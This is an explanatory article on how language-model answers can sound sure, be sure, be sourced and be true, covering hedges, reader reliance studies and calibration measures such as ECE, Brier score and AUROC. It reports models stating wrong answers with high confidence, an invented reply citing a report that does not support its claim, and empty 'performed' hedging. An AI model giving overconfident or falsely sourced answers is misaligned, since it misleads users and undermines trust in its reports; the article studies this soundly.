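# Hedging and verified truth in language-model answers

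## How a model's answer can sound sure, be sure, be sourced and be true

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, one word or word fragment at a time, from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing. People use these models, often through chatbots like ChatGPT, to look up facts, and some of the answers are wrong. A false statement from a model usually reads as smoothly as a true one. Developers have tried to address this by having models qualify doubtful answers with "probably" or "I think", and by connecting models to search engines and having them cite the results.

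Wording and evidence bear on different properties of an answer. The answer may sound sure, the model may be sure of it, a source may support it, and it may be true. Calling the model sure means only that it gives the same answer nearly every time someone asks. Any of these four properties can hold without the others.

A single question can show how sounding sure, being sure, being sourced and being true differ: on which US television station did the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debut? Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, included it in SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use it as an example of "long tail" knowledge, meaning facts about things that few texts mention.

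The answer is KVOS-TV, in Bellingham, Washington. Wei and colleagues kept this question only after a second person, who had not seen the first person's answer, gave the same one. Apple TV's *To Serve and Protect* listing for Norway also gives a 1993 premiere on KVOS-TV, but the same paragraph appears word for word elsewhere on the web, so it adds little independent evidence. The answer is also consistent with the producer's location. Canadian Business' *We're number three. We don't try at all* (1997) describes KVOS as an American station with its transmitter in Bellingham and a signal that covered the Vancouver region. Flaherty, British Columbia's Information and Privacy Commissioner, investigated a dispute over showing the faces of people whom the police had stopped. The resulting report, *Investigation P95-004* (1995), identifies the producer of the series as KF Media, a Vancouver company,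 but does not name the station.

### Answering from parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what text it produces. They are set mostly during pretraining, when the model repeatedly predicts the next word of existing texts and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters each time to make the actual next word more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nobody labels the statements in those texts as true or false, and that the model receives only examples of fluent language.

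To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. For a question *q* and an answer consisting of the pieces *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ | *q*) = P(*a*₁ | *q*) × P(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)

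Each factor is the probability of one piece, given the question and the pieces before it. None of the factors measures whether the answer is true. Suppose that, after the words "The series debuted on", a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to KVOS-TV (the right station), 0.35 to KIRO-TV in Seattle, and the rest to other stations. In 100 runs, it will name KVOS-TV about 40 times and KIRO-TV about 35 times, and the sentences will differ only in the call sign.

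Models nevertheless get a great many facts right in this way, because the training texts repeat them. They have more trouble with facts that are both rare and arbitrary. OpenAI contrasts spelling, which follows consistent patterns that a model can learn, with a pet's birthday, which no pattern predicts. The debut of an obscure police series is more like the birthday. A model might infer from general patterns that a Canadian programme on a US station probably ran near the border, but to pick out KVOS-TV from the border stations, it must have retained that fact from the few texts that contain it. If it has not, it still produces a call sign in the same way.

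A language model will probably answer without a "perhaps". Yona and colleagues observe that models that have only been pretrained rarely express doubt, because so much of the text on the internet sounds authoritative.

### Answering with a search tool

Many systems can look things up. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a model using its web search product first determines whether it can answer without up-to-date information. If it can't, it sends queries to the search tool, gets back results that each include a title, a web address and a snippet of text, and then writes its reply. OpenAI's developer guide documents further steps, in which a model opens a page or searches within it, and replies include inline citations by default. In one of OpenAI's interfaces the model always searches before responding, but in another it can skip the search. If two people ask the same company's models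 the same question, one may therefore get an answer based on a search while the other does not.

The search results are added to the question in the model's context, the text on which each prediction depends. The model then makes the same calculation as before, conditioned on more text. A snippet containing the words "premiered on KVOS-TV" will make KVOS-TV a far more probable continuation. But the parameters still affect every prediction, and some claims with a citation come from them rather than from the cited page, as *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) documents.

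Evaluators therefore test the two ways of answering separately. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between tests of what a model can recall from its parameters, which run without tools, and tests that supply a text or a search engine. A system with search might answer the KVOS question correctly even if its model retained nothing about the series. The correct answer would be evidence about the search engine and the model's ability to use a result, but not about what the model would do without search.

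### Why the text does not show where a fact came from

The wording alone doesn't show how a model arrived at an answer. "The series debuted on KVOS-TV" reads the same whether the model found the name in a search result or gave it only slightly more probability than other stations. During pretraining, each document slightly adjusts the same shared set of weights, so facts aren't stored with their sources, and the finished sentence carries no record of which documents influenced it.

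A reader can ask the model where it got the answer, but the reply is also generated text. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) calls this reply a "source report" and treats it as a claim about how the answer came about, which may be wrong like any other claim. In one mechanism the paper considers, the model reports a source by assessing whether the answer is compatible with what its parameters contain, without drawing on any record of how it produced the answer.

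Tracing an answer back to training data takes separate tools, which serve more than one purpose. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) separates data attribution, the search for the training examples that most influenced a model's behaviour, from fact attribution, the search for facts that support a given answer. A web page might state that the series debuted on KVOS-TV and yet have had almost no effect on the model's parameters. The OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word, but a match does not establish that the passage caused the output. *DataDignity* (2026) likewise warns that a document's high rank under its own scoring is evidence that the document supports the response, but does not establish what caused the response.

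### The terms, and where they come apart

A *claim* is one statement that can be true or false by itself. Answers often contain several. "KVOS-TV in Bellingham first aired the series in 1998" gets the station and the city right but the year wrong, so the sentence as a whole can't be labeled simply true or false. Some statements need context before anyone can check them. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "He was 25 years old", which becomes a claim only once the reader knows that "he" is George Harrison and that the sentence refers to his age when his first solo album was released.

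A *hedge* is wording, such as "probably" or "I think", that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim. It doesn't change the claim itself, so "probably KIRO-TV" still names the wrong station. An *abstention*, such as "I don't know", withholds the claim. It cannot name the wrong station, but it can withhold a correct answer that the model would have given on most other attempts.

*Expressed confidence* is how sure the answer sounds, whether in words or as a stated percentage. *Internal confidence* is how strongly the model favours an answer, and one way to estimate it is to ask the same question many times. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and counted how often the most frequent answer came up. This estimate is a statistic about outputs and doesn't require the model to feel doubt. If a model names KIRO-TV in only 35 of 100 runs but does so without hedging every time, its expressed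 confidence is higher than its internal confidence. If it names KIRO-TV in 95 runs and the answer is wrong, its internal confidence is high even though the answer is false. Over many answers, researchers can measure whether confidence matches accuracy (calibration) and whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones (discrimination), but unless a model scores perfectly, any one answer can still be confident and wrong.

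*Support* is a relation between a claim and a source. Rashkin and colleagues say that a source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would accept "According to P, s". The reader may have to make a small inference. A text that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when it was released, although the text doesn't state his age. Rashkin and colleagues explicitly leave the quality of the source and the factual accuracy of the claim to other measures.

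Apple TV's English-language listing for *To Serve and Protect* gives 2016 as the year of release, so the claim that the series came out in 2016 has a source. The claim is false of the original series, because Flaherty's report describes it as a programme already on the air in March 1995. The 2016 date is presumably that of a streaming edition. The same listing names KVOS-TV as the studio, which ties the station to the series but does not support the true claim that the series debuted there.

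*Truth* means that the claim matches the world. Evaluators cannot check the world directly for every answer they grade, so they use reference answers, which can themselves be wrong. Wei and colleagues estimate that SimpleQA has an error rate of around 3%. Common causes include ambiguous questions and reputable sources that contradict each other.

Authors agree least on the meaning of *hallucination*. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", but in the same article describes them as cases where a model answers *confidently* and falsely. Yona and colleagues adopt the narrower reading. They treat a false statement with an appropriate hedge as a hypothesis, so "probably KIRO-TV" could be an error without being a hallucination. Wei and colleagues include answers that evidence does not substantiate, so their definition covers unsupported claims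 even if they turn out to be true. "Plausible but false" is the more convenient default because it leaves open whether a hedge excuses an error.

### Six replies to one question

Here are six invented replies to the question about the debut of *To Serve and Protect*.

| Type of reply | Wording | How sure does it sound? | Does it have a source? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat and right | "It debuted on KVOS-TV." | Sure | No | Yes |
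| Flat and wrong | "It debuted on KIRO-TV." | Sure | No | No |
| Hedged and right | "I think it was KVOS-TV, but I'm not certain." | Unsure | No | Yes |
| Hedged and wrong | "It was probably KIRO-TV." | Fairly unsure | No | No |
| Abstention | "I don't know." | Makes no claim about the station | No | Neither true nor false about the station |
| Wrong with a citation | "It debuted on KIRO-TV, according to the British Columbia privacy commissioner's 1995 report." | Sure | Cites one, which does not support the claim | No |

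The table has no column for internal confidence because nobody can determine it from a single reply. A model that answers "KIRO-TV" without hedging might give that answer almost every time, or it might name another station on the next attempt.

A reader who does not already know the answer cannot tell the two flat replies apart, or the two hedged ones, although the hedged replies at least suggest that the reader should check. The value of that suggestion depends on whether the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. If it hedges every answer alike, the reader learns nothing about this one from the "probably". "I don't know" does not mislead the reader about the station, but it gives them nothing to look up.

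The reply with the citation is likely to impress a reader who treats a reference as a guarantee. Flaherty's report exists, covers the right series and dates from the right period, but it doesn't name a station. The reader can learn this only by opening the report, because a correct reply with a sound citation would look the same. Even then, the reader wouldn't know the right station. Finding it requires verification, which means checking the claim against evidence that doesn't depend on the model's word.

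What can a reader learn from cautious wording about whether a claim is true? What else does the reader, or anyone evaluating a model, need before relying on the claim?

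## What a hedge says and what readers take from it

Hedges such as "probably" express what linguists call epistemic stance, which *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) describes as a speaker's degree of commitment to the content of a statement. A hedge doesn't change that content, so an evaluator can remove "probably" from "The series probably debuted on KIRO-TV", compare the rest with the reference answer, KVOS-TV, and mark the claim false.

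Some words that people call hedges, such as "about" and "roughly", change the claim itself rather than how sure the writer sounds. If the series first aired in 1993, "it first aired in about 1992" is arguably true, but "it probably first aired in 1992" contains a false claim. Deliberate vagueness also changes the claim. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) edited AI-written biographies so that, for example, a move "to Paris in 1950" became a move "to another country in the 1950s". The new version sounds just as sure but would be true in many more circumstances. An evaluator who mistook the edit for a hedge would grade a claim that the answer no longer makes.

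A speaker who says "probably" is arguably also claiming that their evidence favours KIRO-TV over the other stations. That claim could be true even though the series debuted elsewhere, just as a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has not said anything false if the day stays dry. But the evaluator of a language model has a reference answer for the station and usually nothing comparable for the evidence, so it is more practical to grade the claim about the station as right or wrong and to judge the use of "probably" over many answers.

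### Awkward cases

"The series may have debuted on KIRO-TV" is harder to grade. Taken literally, it asserts only a possibility, so hardly anything could refute it, and a model could say the same of every station in Washington State. But someone who asked for the station will take the sentence as an answer, and that answer is wrong. It is probably best to grade such a sentence as a weakly held claim if it names only one station, and to treat "it may have been KIRO-TV or KVOS-TV" as a shortlist that contains the right answer but does not pick it.

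"Sources suggest that it debuted on KIRO-TV" moves responsibility from the speaker to the sources. It makes two claims, one about the station and one about what sources say, and either could be true without the other. The reader can check the claim about sources only if the answer names them. Bakhshi counts phrases like "according to" and "suggests" as genuine signs of evidence, but the method records only wording, so a text that cited an invented study would score as well as one that cited a real one.

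Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) observe in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that users often accept incorrect answers despite blanket disclaimers, such as the standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. This is unsurprising because such a notice, like a hedge on every answer, gives readers no reason to check one sentence before another.

A hedge can also be attached to the wrong claim. In the sentence "KVOS-TV, which I believe is in Bellingham, first aired the series in 1998," the only error is the year, but the hedge is on the city. A reader who responds to the hedge will look up the city, find that it is correct, and perhaps trust the year more as a result. An evaluator who only counted hedges per answer would find one hedge and one error here, and might credit the model with caution even though it stated the wrong year without a hedge.

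### Hedges that inform and hedges for show

Writers also use cautious phrases out of habit, for politeness or to protect themselves. Bakhshi tries to separate such phrases from informative ones by their form. "Genuine" markers express a degree of likelihood or point to evidence, such as "probably", "judging by the biopsy results" or "we measured". "Performed" markers sound cautious without specifying what is uncertain or why. Bakhshi's examples include calling a relationship "deeply nuanced" and saying "it depends on how one defines causation" without defining it.

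Bakhshi compared 225 argumentative texts in English, 75 each by human experts, human non-experts and language models. The model texts stood out for their empty caution. They contained 0.114 performed markers per sentence, or about one in every nine sentences, which was about twice the rate in the texts by experts (0.057) and non-experts (0.058). The models used 0.242 genuine markers per sentence, fewer than the experts (0.283) but more than the non-experts (0.182).

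Bakhshi's summary score understates this. It divides the rate of genuine markers by the rate of performed markers plus one, which prevents division by zero. Because the rates are far below one, the performed markers have little effect on the score, and the models (0.217) score higher than the non-experts (0.172). Dividing the average rates directly puts the models last, with about 2.1 genuine markers per performed marker, compared with 3.1 for the non-experts and 5.0 for the experts.

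These figures are only suggestive. A language model did the annotation, and Bakhshi did not check its reliability against human coders. The prompts for the model texts also included an instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this instruction reduced performed hesitancy, but it could just as well have encouraged it. Since the method doesn't check any facts, a "genuine" marker may still be attached to a claim that warrants no doubt, or to one that warrants much more doubt than the marker expresses.

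Readers explain a machine's hedging in different ways. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 186 people who had used a fictional AI search engine why it hedged. Most (102) thought the system had been unable to answer the particular question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected other reasons, such as avoiding liability or appearing more human. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" as a legal precaution has little reason to check that answer more carefully than any other.

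### Turning words into numbers

To compare wording with accuracy, researchers need to turn hedges like "probably" into numbers. The obvious method is to show people a sentence and ask how confident it sounds on a scale from 0 to 100. Earlier work often relied on ratings of a fixed list of 18 phrases, a small sample of the ways a model can hedge.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) built a much larger collection. They asked four language models to answer 200 SimpleQA questions at five levels of confidence, from highly confident to completely uncertain, with ten wordings per level. This produced 40,000 sentences. They sampled 10,000 of these and had five crowd workers rate each one. Each survey contained 105 sentences, including five that experts had already rated, and the researchers discarded the whole survey if the worker's scores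 differed too much from the experts'.

The ratings were still noisy. Some workers gave 100 to sentences that refused to answer, although the instructions called for 0. They might have been rating how firmly the sentence refused. Tao and colleagues therefore identified workers who had consistently followed this instruction and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their ratings at each level of confidence. They then kept only the ratings, from any worker, within one standard deviation of the mean. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences still had the three ratings required for the final test set.

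Tao and colleagues used these data to train a small language model to score sentences. Its mean squared error against the human averages was 50.7, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 7 points on the 100-point scale. GPT-5, asked directly for a score, had an error of 183.2, or about 13.5 points. The small model is also nearly free to run, which matters when scoring thousands of answers. But the screening had helped create the consensus that the model was trained to match. A cut at one standard deviation removes about a third of the ratings even when they follow a normal distribution and every rater is careful, so some of the discarded ratings presumably reflected honest disagreement.

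That disagreement is worth keeping, according to Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. They represent each phrase by a distribution of perceived confidence instead of one number. They use the beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β:

mean = α / (α + β)  concentration = α + β

The mean gives the average reading of the phrase, and the concentration shows how closely the readings agree. Two phrases can both have a mean of 0.7 but differ in spread. If α = 7 and β = 3, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and most readings lie fairly near the average. If α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, it is about 0.32, and the readings cluster near 0 and near 1. A table that listed both phrases as "70%" would hide the second phrase's split between near-disbelief and near-certainty. The ratings in Yeh and colleagues' phrase list, however,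 come from language models, each of which scored every sentence three times. The spread in their list is therefore a spread among models' scores, and human readers may disagree more, or over different phrases.

People disagree about how much certainty a phrase expresses. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three people per language sort phrases as expressing weak, moderate or strong certainty. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.45 for English, 0.44 for French, 0.38 for German, 0.37 for Japanese and 0.26 for Mandarin. These values are low for a choice among three broad categories, especially since Rathi and colleagues had picked the raters from those who best matched their own judgments in a trial round. The raters mostly agreed on weak phrases but differed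 over where "moderate" ends and "strong" begins.

Another way to measure a phrase is to see how many people act on it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, report the share of participants who relied on an answer in a simulated trivia task, phrase by phrase:

| How the answer begins | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
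| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The phrases rank in the expected order, but the gaps between them are less predictable. "Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" are near-synonyms in most dictionaries, but their rates are 16 points apart. Part of that gap may be chance. The rates move in steps of 4 points, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so "I am sure it's" (84%) and "I'm sure it's" (88%) may differ by a single response. The figures do show that people react strongly to an explicit "not sure", and that the differences between phrases in the middle of the scale are unclear.

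### What readers know and what the model's numbers show

Most answers carry no hedge, and readers must judge them by their general tone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' judgments with the model's internal confidence, estimated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers or to its own answer being true. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and stated how likely each answer was to be correct. These models are now old, but the experiment is mainly about the readers.

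The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but very little of that information reached readers through the text. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. It was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' probabilities, but only 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

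In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the added length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of the answer and its certainty). A long explanation may therefore cancel part of the hedge's effect.

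They then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's probabilities, so that "not sure" appeared only on low-confidence answers. To test this, they selected, after the fact, the responses in which wording and probability agreed. For these responses, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Readers could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

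### The same hedge in another language

How much a hedge lowers reliance also depends on how common hedging is in the language. In everyday Japanese, people normally state things with phrases equivalent to "I think" and "maybe". Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o followed this norm when prompted to express its certainty. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions of certainty were weak, whereas nearly all in English were moderate or strong.

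This may not make Japanese readers safer. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, and gave them difficult geography questions, 30 in English and 30 in the other language. Participants saw only the opening of the AI's answer, such as "It is most likely", and chose between using the answer and looking it up later. The Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, apparently because they took the hedge as ordinary politeness. They also relied on strong expressions more often in Japanese (79% of the time) than in English (66%).

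Rathi and colleagues multiply this reliance rate by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o the result is 7.5% in English (66.3% × 11.3%) and 11.7% in Japanese (78.9% × 14.9%). They interpret it as the probability that a person relies on a wrong answer when the model sounds certain. It is better treated as a rough index, because the error rates come from multiple-choice exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. The comparison between languages is more robust because participants served as their own controls. It implies that a developer can't translate English hedges and expect the same caution from readers.

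### When the answer is right and when it is wrong

A reader who relies less on an AI system will avoid some of its errors but also reject some of its correct answers. The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows both effects. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer, and all participants could search the web. Some participants saw no AI answers. The rest saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. One group saw no hedges. In a second group, a random half of the answers began with a first-person hedge like "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in a third, half began with an impersonal one like "It's not clear, but it seems".

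First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal hedges moved both figures in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. An exploratory analysis splits the results by whether the AI was right:

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
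|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Hedging helped people when the AI was wrong but harmed them somewhat when it was right. People who saw a wrong answer, even a hedged one, still did worse than people who saw no AI answer. One reason is that people who saw an AI answer did less research of their own. Among people who saw no AI answer, 93% searched the web. In the first-person group, about 34% did so after a hedged answer and 23% after an unhedged one, so hedging restored only a small part of the lost checking.

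The first-person hedges also seem to have affected how people treated unhedged answers. When an unhedged answer was wrong, 43.6% of the group shown first-person hedges still got the question right, compared with 33.0% of those who never saw a hedge. These two figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is loose. Seeing "I'm not sure" a few times may have made people warier of the system in general. They also reported less desire to use it.

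Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was right. Readers' accuracy still rose, because the system was wrong half the time and almost any extra distrust helped. It might not help with a more accurate system. In the table, impersonal hedges lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on right answers and raised it by 15.2 points on wrong ones, so placing them at random would help readers only if the system were wrong more than about 43% of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 26%. The estimates are too uncertain to make these thresholds precise, but they show that the more accurate the system is, the more it matters that hedges fall on the errors.

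### Marking the doubtful part, or leaving it out

Marking the individual words or steps that are in doubt might work better than a blanket hedge. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people and eight medical questions, half of which the AI again answered correctly. Participants saw no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or a red tint on individual words. The tinted words increased agreement with the AI. Scores for individual steps left agreement unchanged, but people consulted the web and the linked sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the scores were calculated, so the level of detail alone may not explain the results. One possible explanation is that people take a detailed display as a sign that someone has already checked the answer.

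Do and Geyer asked whether readers should see doubtful claims at all. Their 148 participants, all employees of one company, read AI-written biographies in which 43% of the individual facts were wrong. Some saw the original text unmarked, some saw the wrong parts highlighted, and others saw versions with those parts removed or made vague. They then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, with a Wikipedia link available. They judged correctly 90% of the time with the vague versions, 86% with the removals, 78% with the unmarked original and 66% with the highlighting. The result for the original was not significantly different from any of the others. Participants trusted the system most when they could no longer see the errors.

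This is an argument for omitting doubtful claims instead of hedging them, but it depends on knowing which claims are doubtful. Do and Geyer knew because human annotators had already labelled every fact as correct or incorrect. A system that relies on its own estimates will sometimes remove a true claim and keep a false one, and the reader will then see no sign of doubt where the error is.

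## Why well-calibrated confidence does not make answers accurate

A system that hedges or removes its doubtful claims needs a good estimate of which claims are doubtful. Researchers test such estimates for calibration (how closely confidence matches accuracy) and for discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones). A well-calibrated model can discriminate badly, and it can also be wrong most of the time.

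Three hypothetical models each answer 100 questions and state a confidence with every answer. Model A gets 60 right and always states 60% confidence. Model B also gets 60 right. It states 90% confidence on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right. Model C gets 90 right and always states 100% confidence.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
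| Right answers out of 100 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Expected calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| AUROC (1 is best, 0.5 is chance) | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.5 |

A and B are perfectly calibrated and C is not, but C makes a quarter as many mistakes as either of them.

### Expected calibration error

Perfect calibration means that, of all answers given with confidence *p*, a share *p* is right:

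P(right | confidence = *p*) = *p*

A test rarely contains enough answers at exactly 73% to check this, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence in a bin, weighted by the number of answers *n*ₖ in each bin *k* out of *N* in total:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − mean confidenceₖ|

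All of A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so the gap is zero. B's answers fall into two bins, with no gap in either. C's answers fall into one bin, with a gap of 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10.

A gets a perfect score as long as its constant figure matches its average accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that such a model can look well calibrated while giving no information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

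ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model says 91% on 50 questions and gets all of them right, then says 99% on another 50 and gets 45 right. It is less accurate on the questions where it is more confident. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 answers fall in the top bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero. With twenty, the two groups fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.09.

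### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence *p*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Each of A's 60 right answers adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each of its 40 wrong ones adds 0.36, for a total of 24 and an average of 0.24. C's 90 right answers add nothing, and each of its 10 errors adds the maximum of 1.

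A model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The remainder, *p*(1 − *p*), is the price of not knowing, and honesty doesn't reduce it.

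Applying the same identity to groups of answers with equal stated confidence splits the whole score into three parts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*)(*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)²

resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*)(*a*ₖ − *a*)²

uncertainty = *a*(1 − *a*)

Here *p*ₖ is the confidence stated in group *k*, *a*ₖ is the accuracy in that group, and *a* is the overall accuracy. Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is high when the groups differ a lot in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

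| Part | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

B's advantage over A comes entirely from its resolution. C beats B only because it is right more often. If C said 90% every time, its score would improve from 0.10 to 0.09, but it would still make the same ten mistakes.

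Comparing models by Brier score can mislead because accuracy affects the score so much. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875, which is better than Model A's score. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure as a baseline for 15 closed models, each of which answered 200 multiple-choice questions three times. Five models scored worse than the baseline. This is weaker evidence against them than it may seem, because Model A would also score worse, although it is perfectly calibrated and right more than twice as often as the guesser.

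A fairer comparison is between each Brier score and its uncertainty term, the score a model with the same accuracy would get by stating its average accuracy every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model in the test at 82.7%, scored 0.103 against an uncertainty term of 0.143, so its confidence improved the score by 28%. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105 against an uncertainty term of 0.208, an improvement of about half. The two Brier scores are nearly equal, but the volunteer's confidence was a much better guide to which answers to trust.

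### AUROC

AUROC measures only discrimination, by comparing the confidence of every right answer with that of every wrong one. Model B has 60 right and 40 wrong answers, which makes 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 15 × 5 = 75, and the other 750 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 ≈ 0.81. For A and C, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

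AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. B would still score 0.81 if its confidence values were 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 30%, though a reader would then learn very little from them. This makes AUROC useful for signals that can't be read as probabilities, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it to ECE and the Brier score for that reason. But a model with a good AUROC may still be wildly overconfident.

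AUROC also doesn't measure how much a model knows. Suppose a user will accept answers only if at most one in ten is wrong. The user can take the 50 answers that B gives at 90% confidence and get 45 right ones, or take all of C's answers and get 90 right ones. B is better only for someone who needs to know which answers to check, because C's ten wrong answers look the same as its right ones.

### Overconfidence is the easier part to fix

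Some recent systems resemble Model C. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question answering by agents and asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. When the evidence was buried, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence at 90 or more for 118 of 123 answers. Its mean confidence on those was 98.4%, but only 81.4% were right. The figures imply that 22 of its 26 wrong answers had a confidence of at least 90%. Not all frontier models are this overconfident. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence ratings more widely and was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean.

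A developer can correct a model's overconfidence after the fact by lowering its probabilities. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) did this for 554 decisions by GPT-4.1 in an image task. The model's raw probabilities averaged 97%, but only 296 of the decisions (53%) were right. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, lowered average confidence to 53%. The ECE fell from 0.442 to 0.157. The AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a change well within chance, and the same 258 decisions were still wrong.

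The correction improved the Brier score from 0.439 to 0.271. This was still slightly worse than 0.249, the uncertainty term for this accuracy, which the model would have scored by stating 53% confidence in every decision. The remaining ECE reflects overconfidence on some decisions and underconfidence on others, which cancelled out to give an average gap between confidence and accuracy of almost zero.

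Discrimination can improve if the model has a better basis for estimating its confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after answering. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.50 when it stated its confidence beforehand and 0.79 when it did so afterwards. For factual recall, the gains across models were modest. A plausible reason is that working through a mathematical problem can reveal a difficulty, while writing down a fact, such as the name of a television station, reveals very little.

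### How well models separate their right answers from their wrong ones

Yona and colleagues collected AUROCs from earlier work and found that they mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. One of their main sources is *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), in which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They then computed the entropy over the groups:

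entropy = −Σ P(*c*) ln P(*c*)

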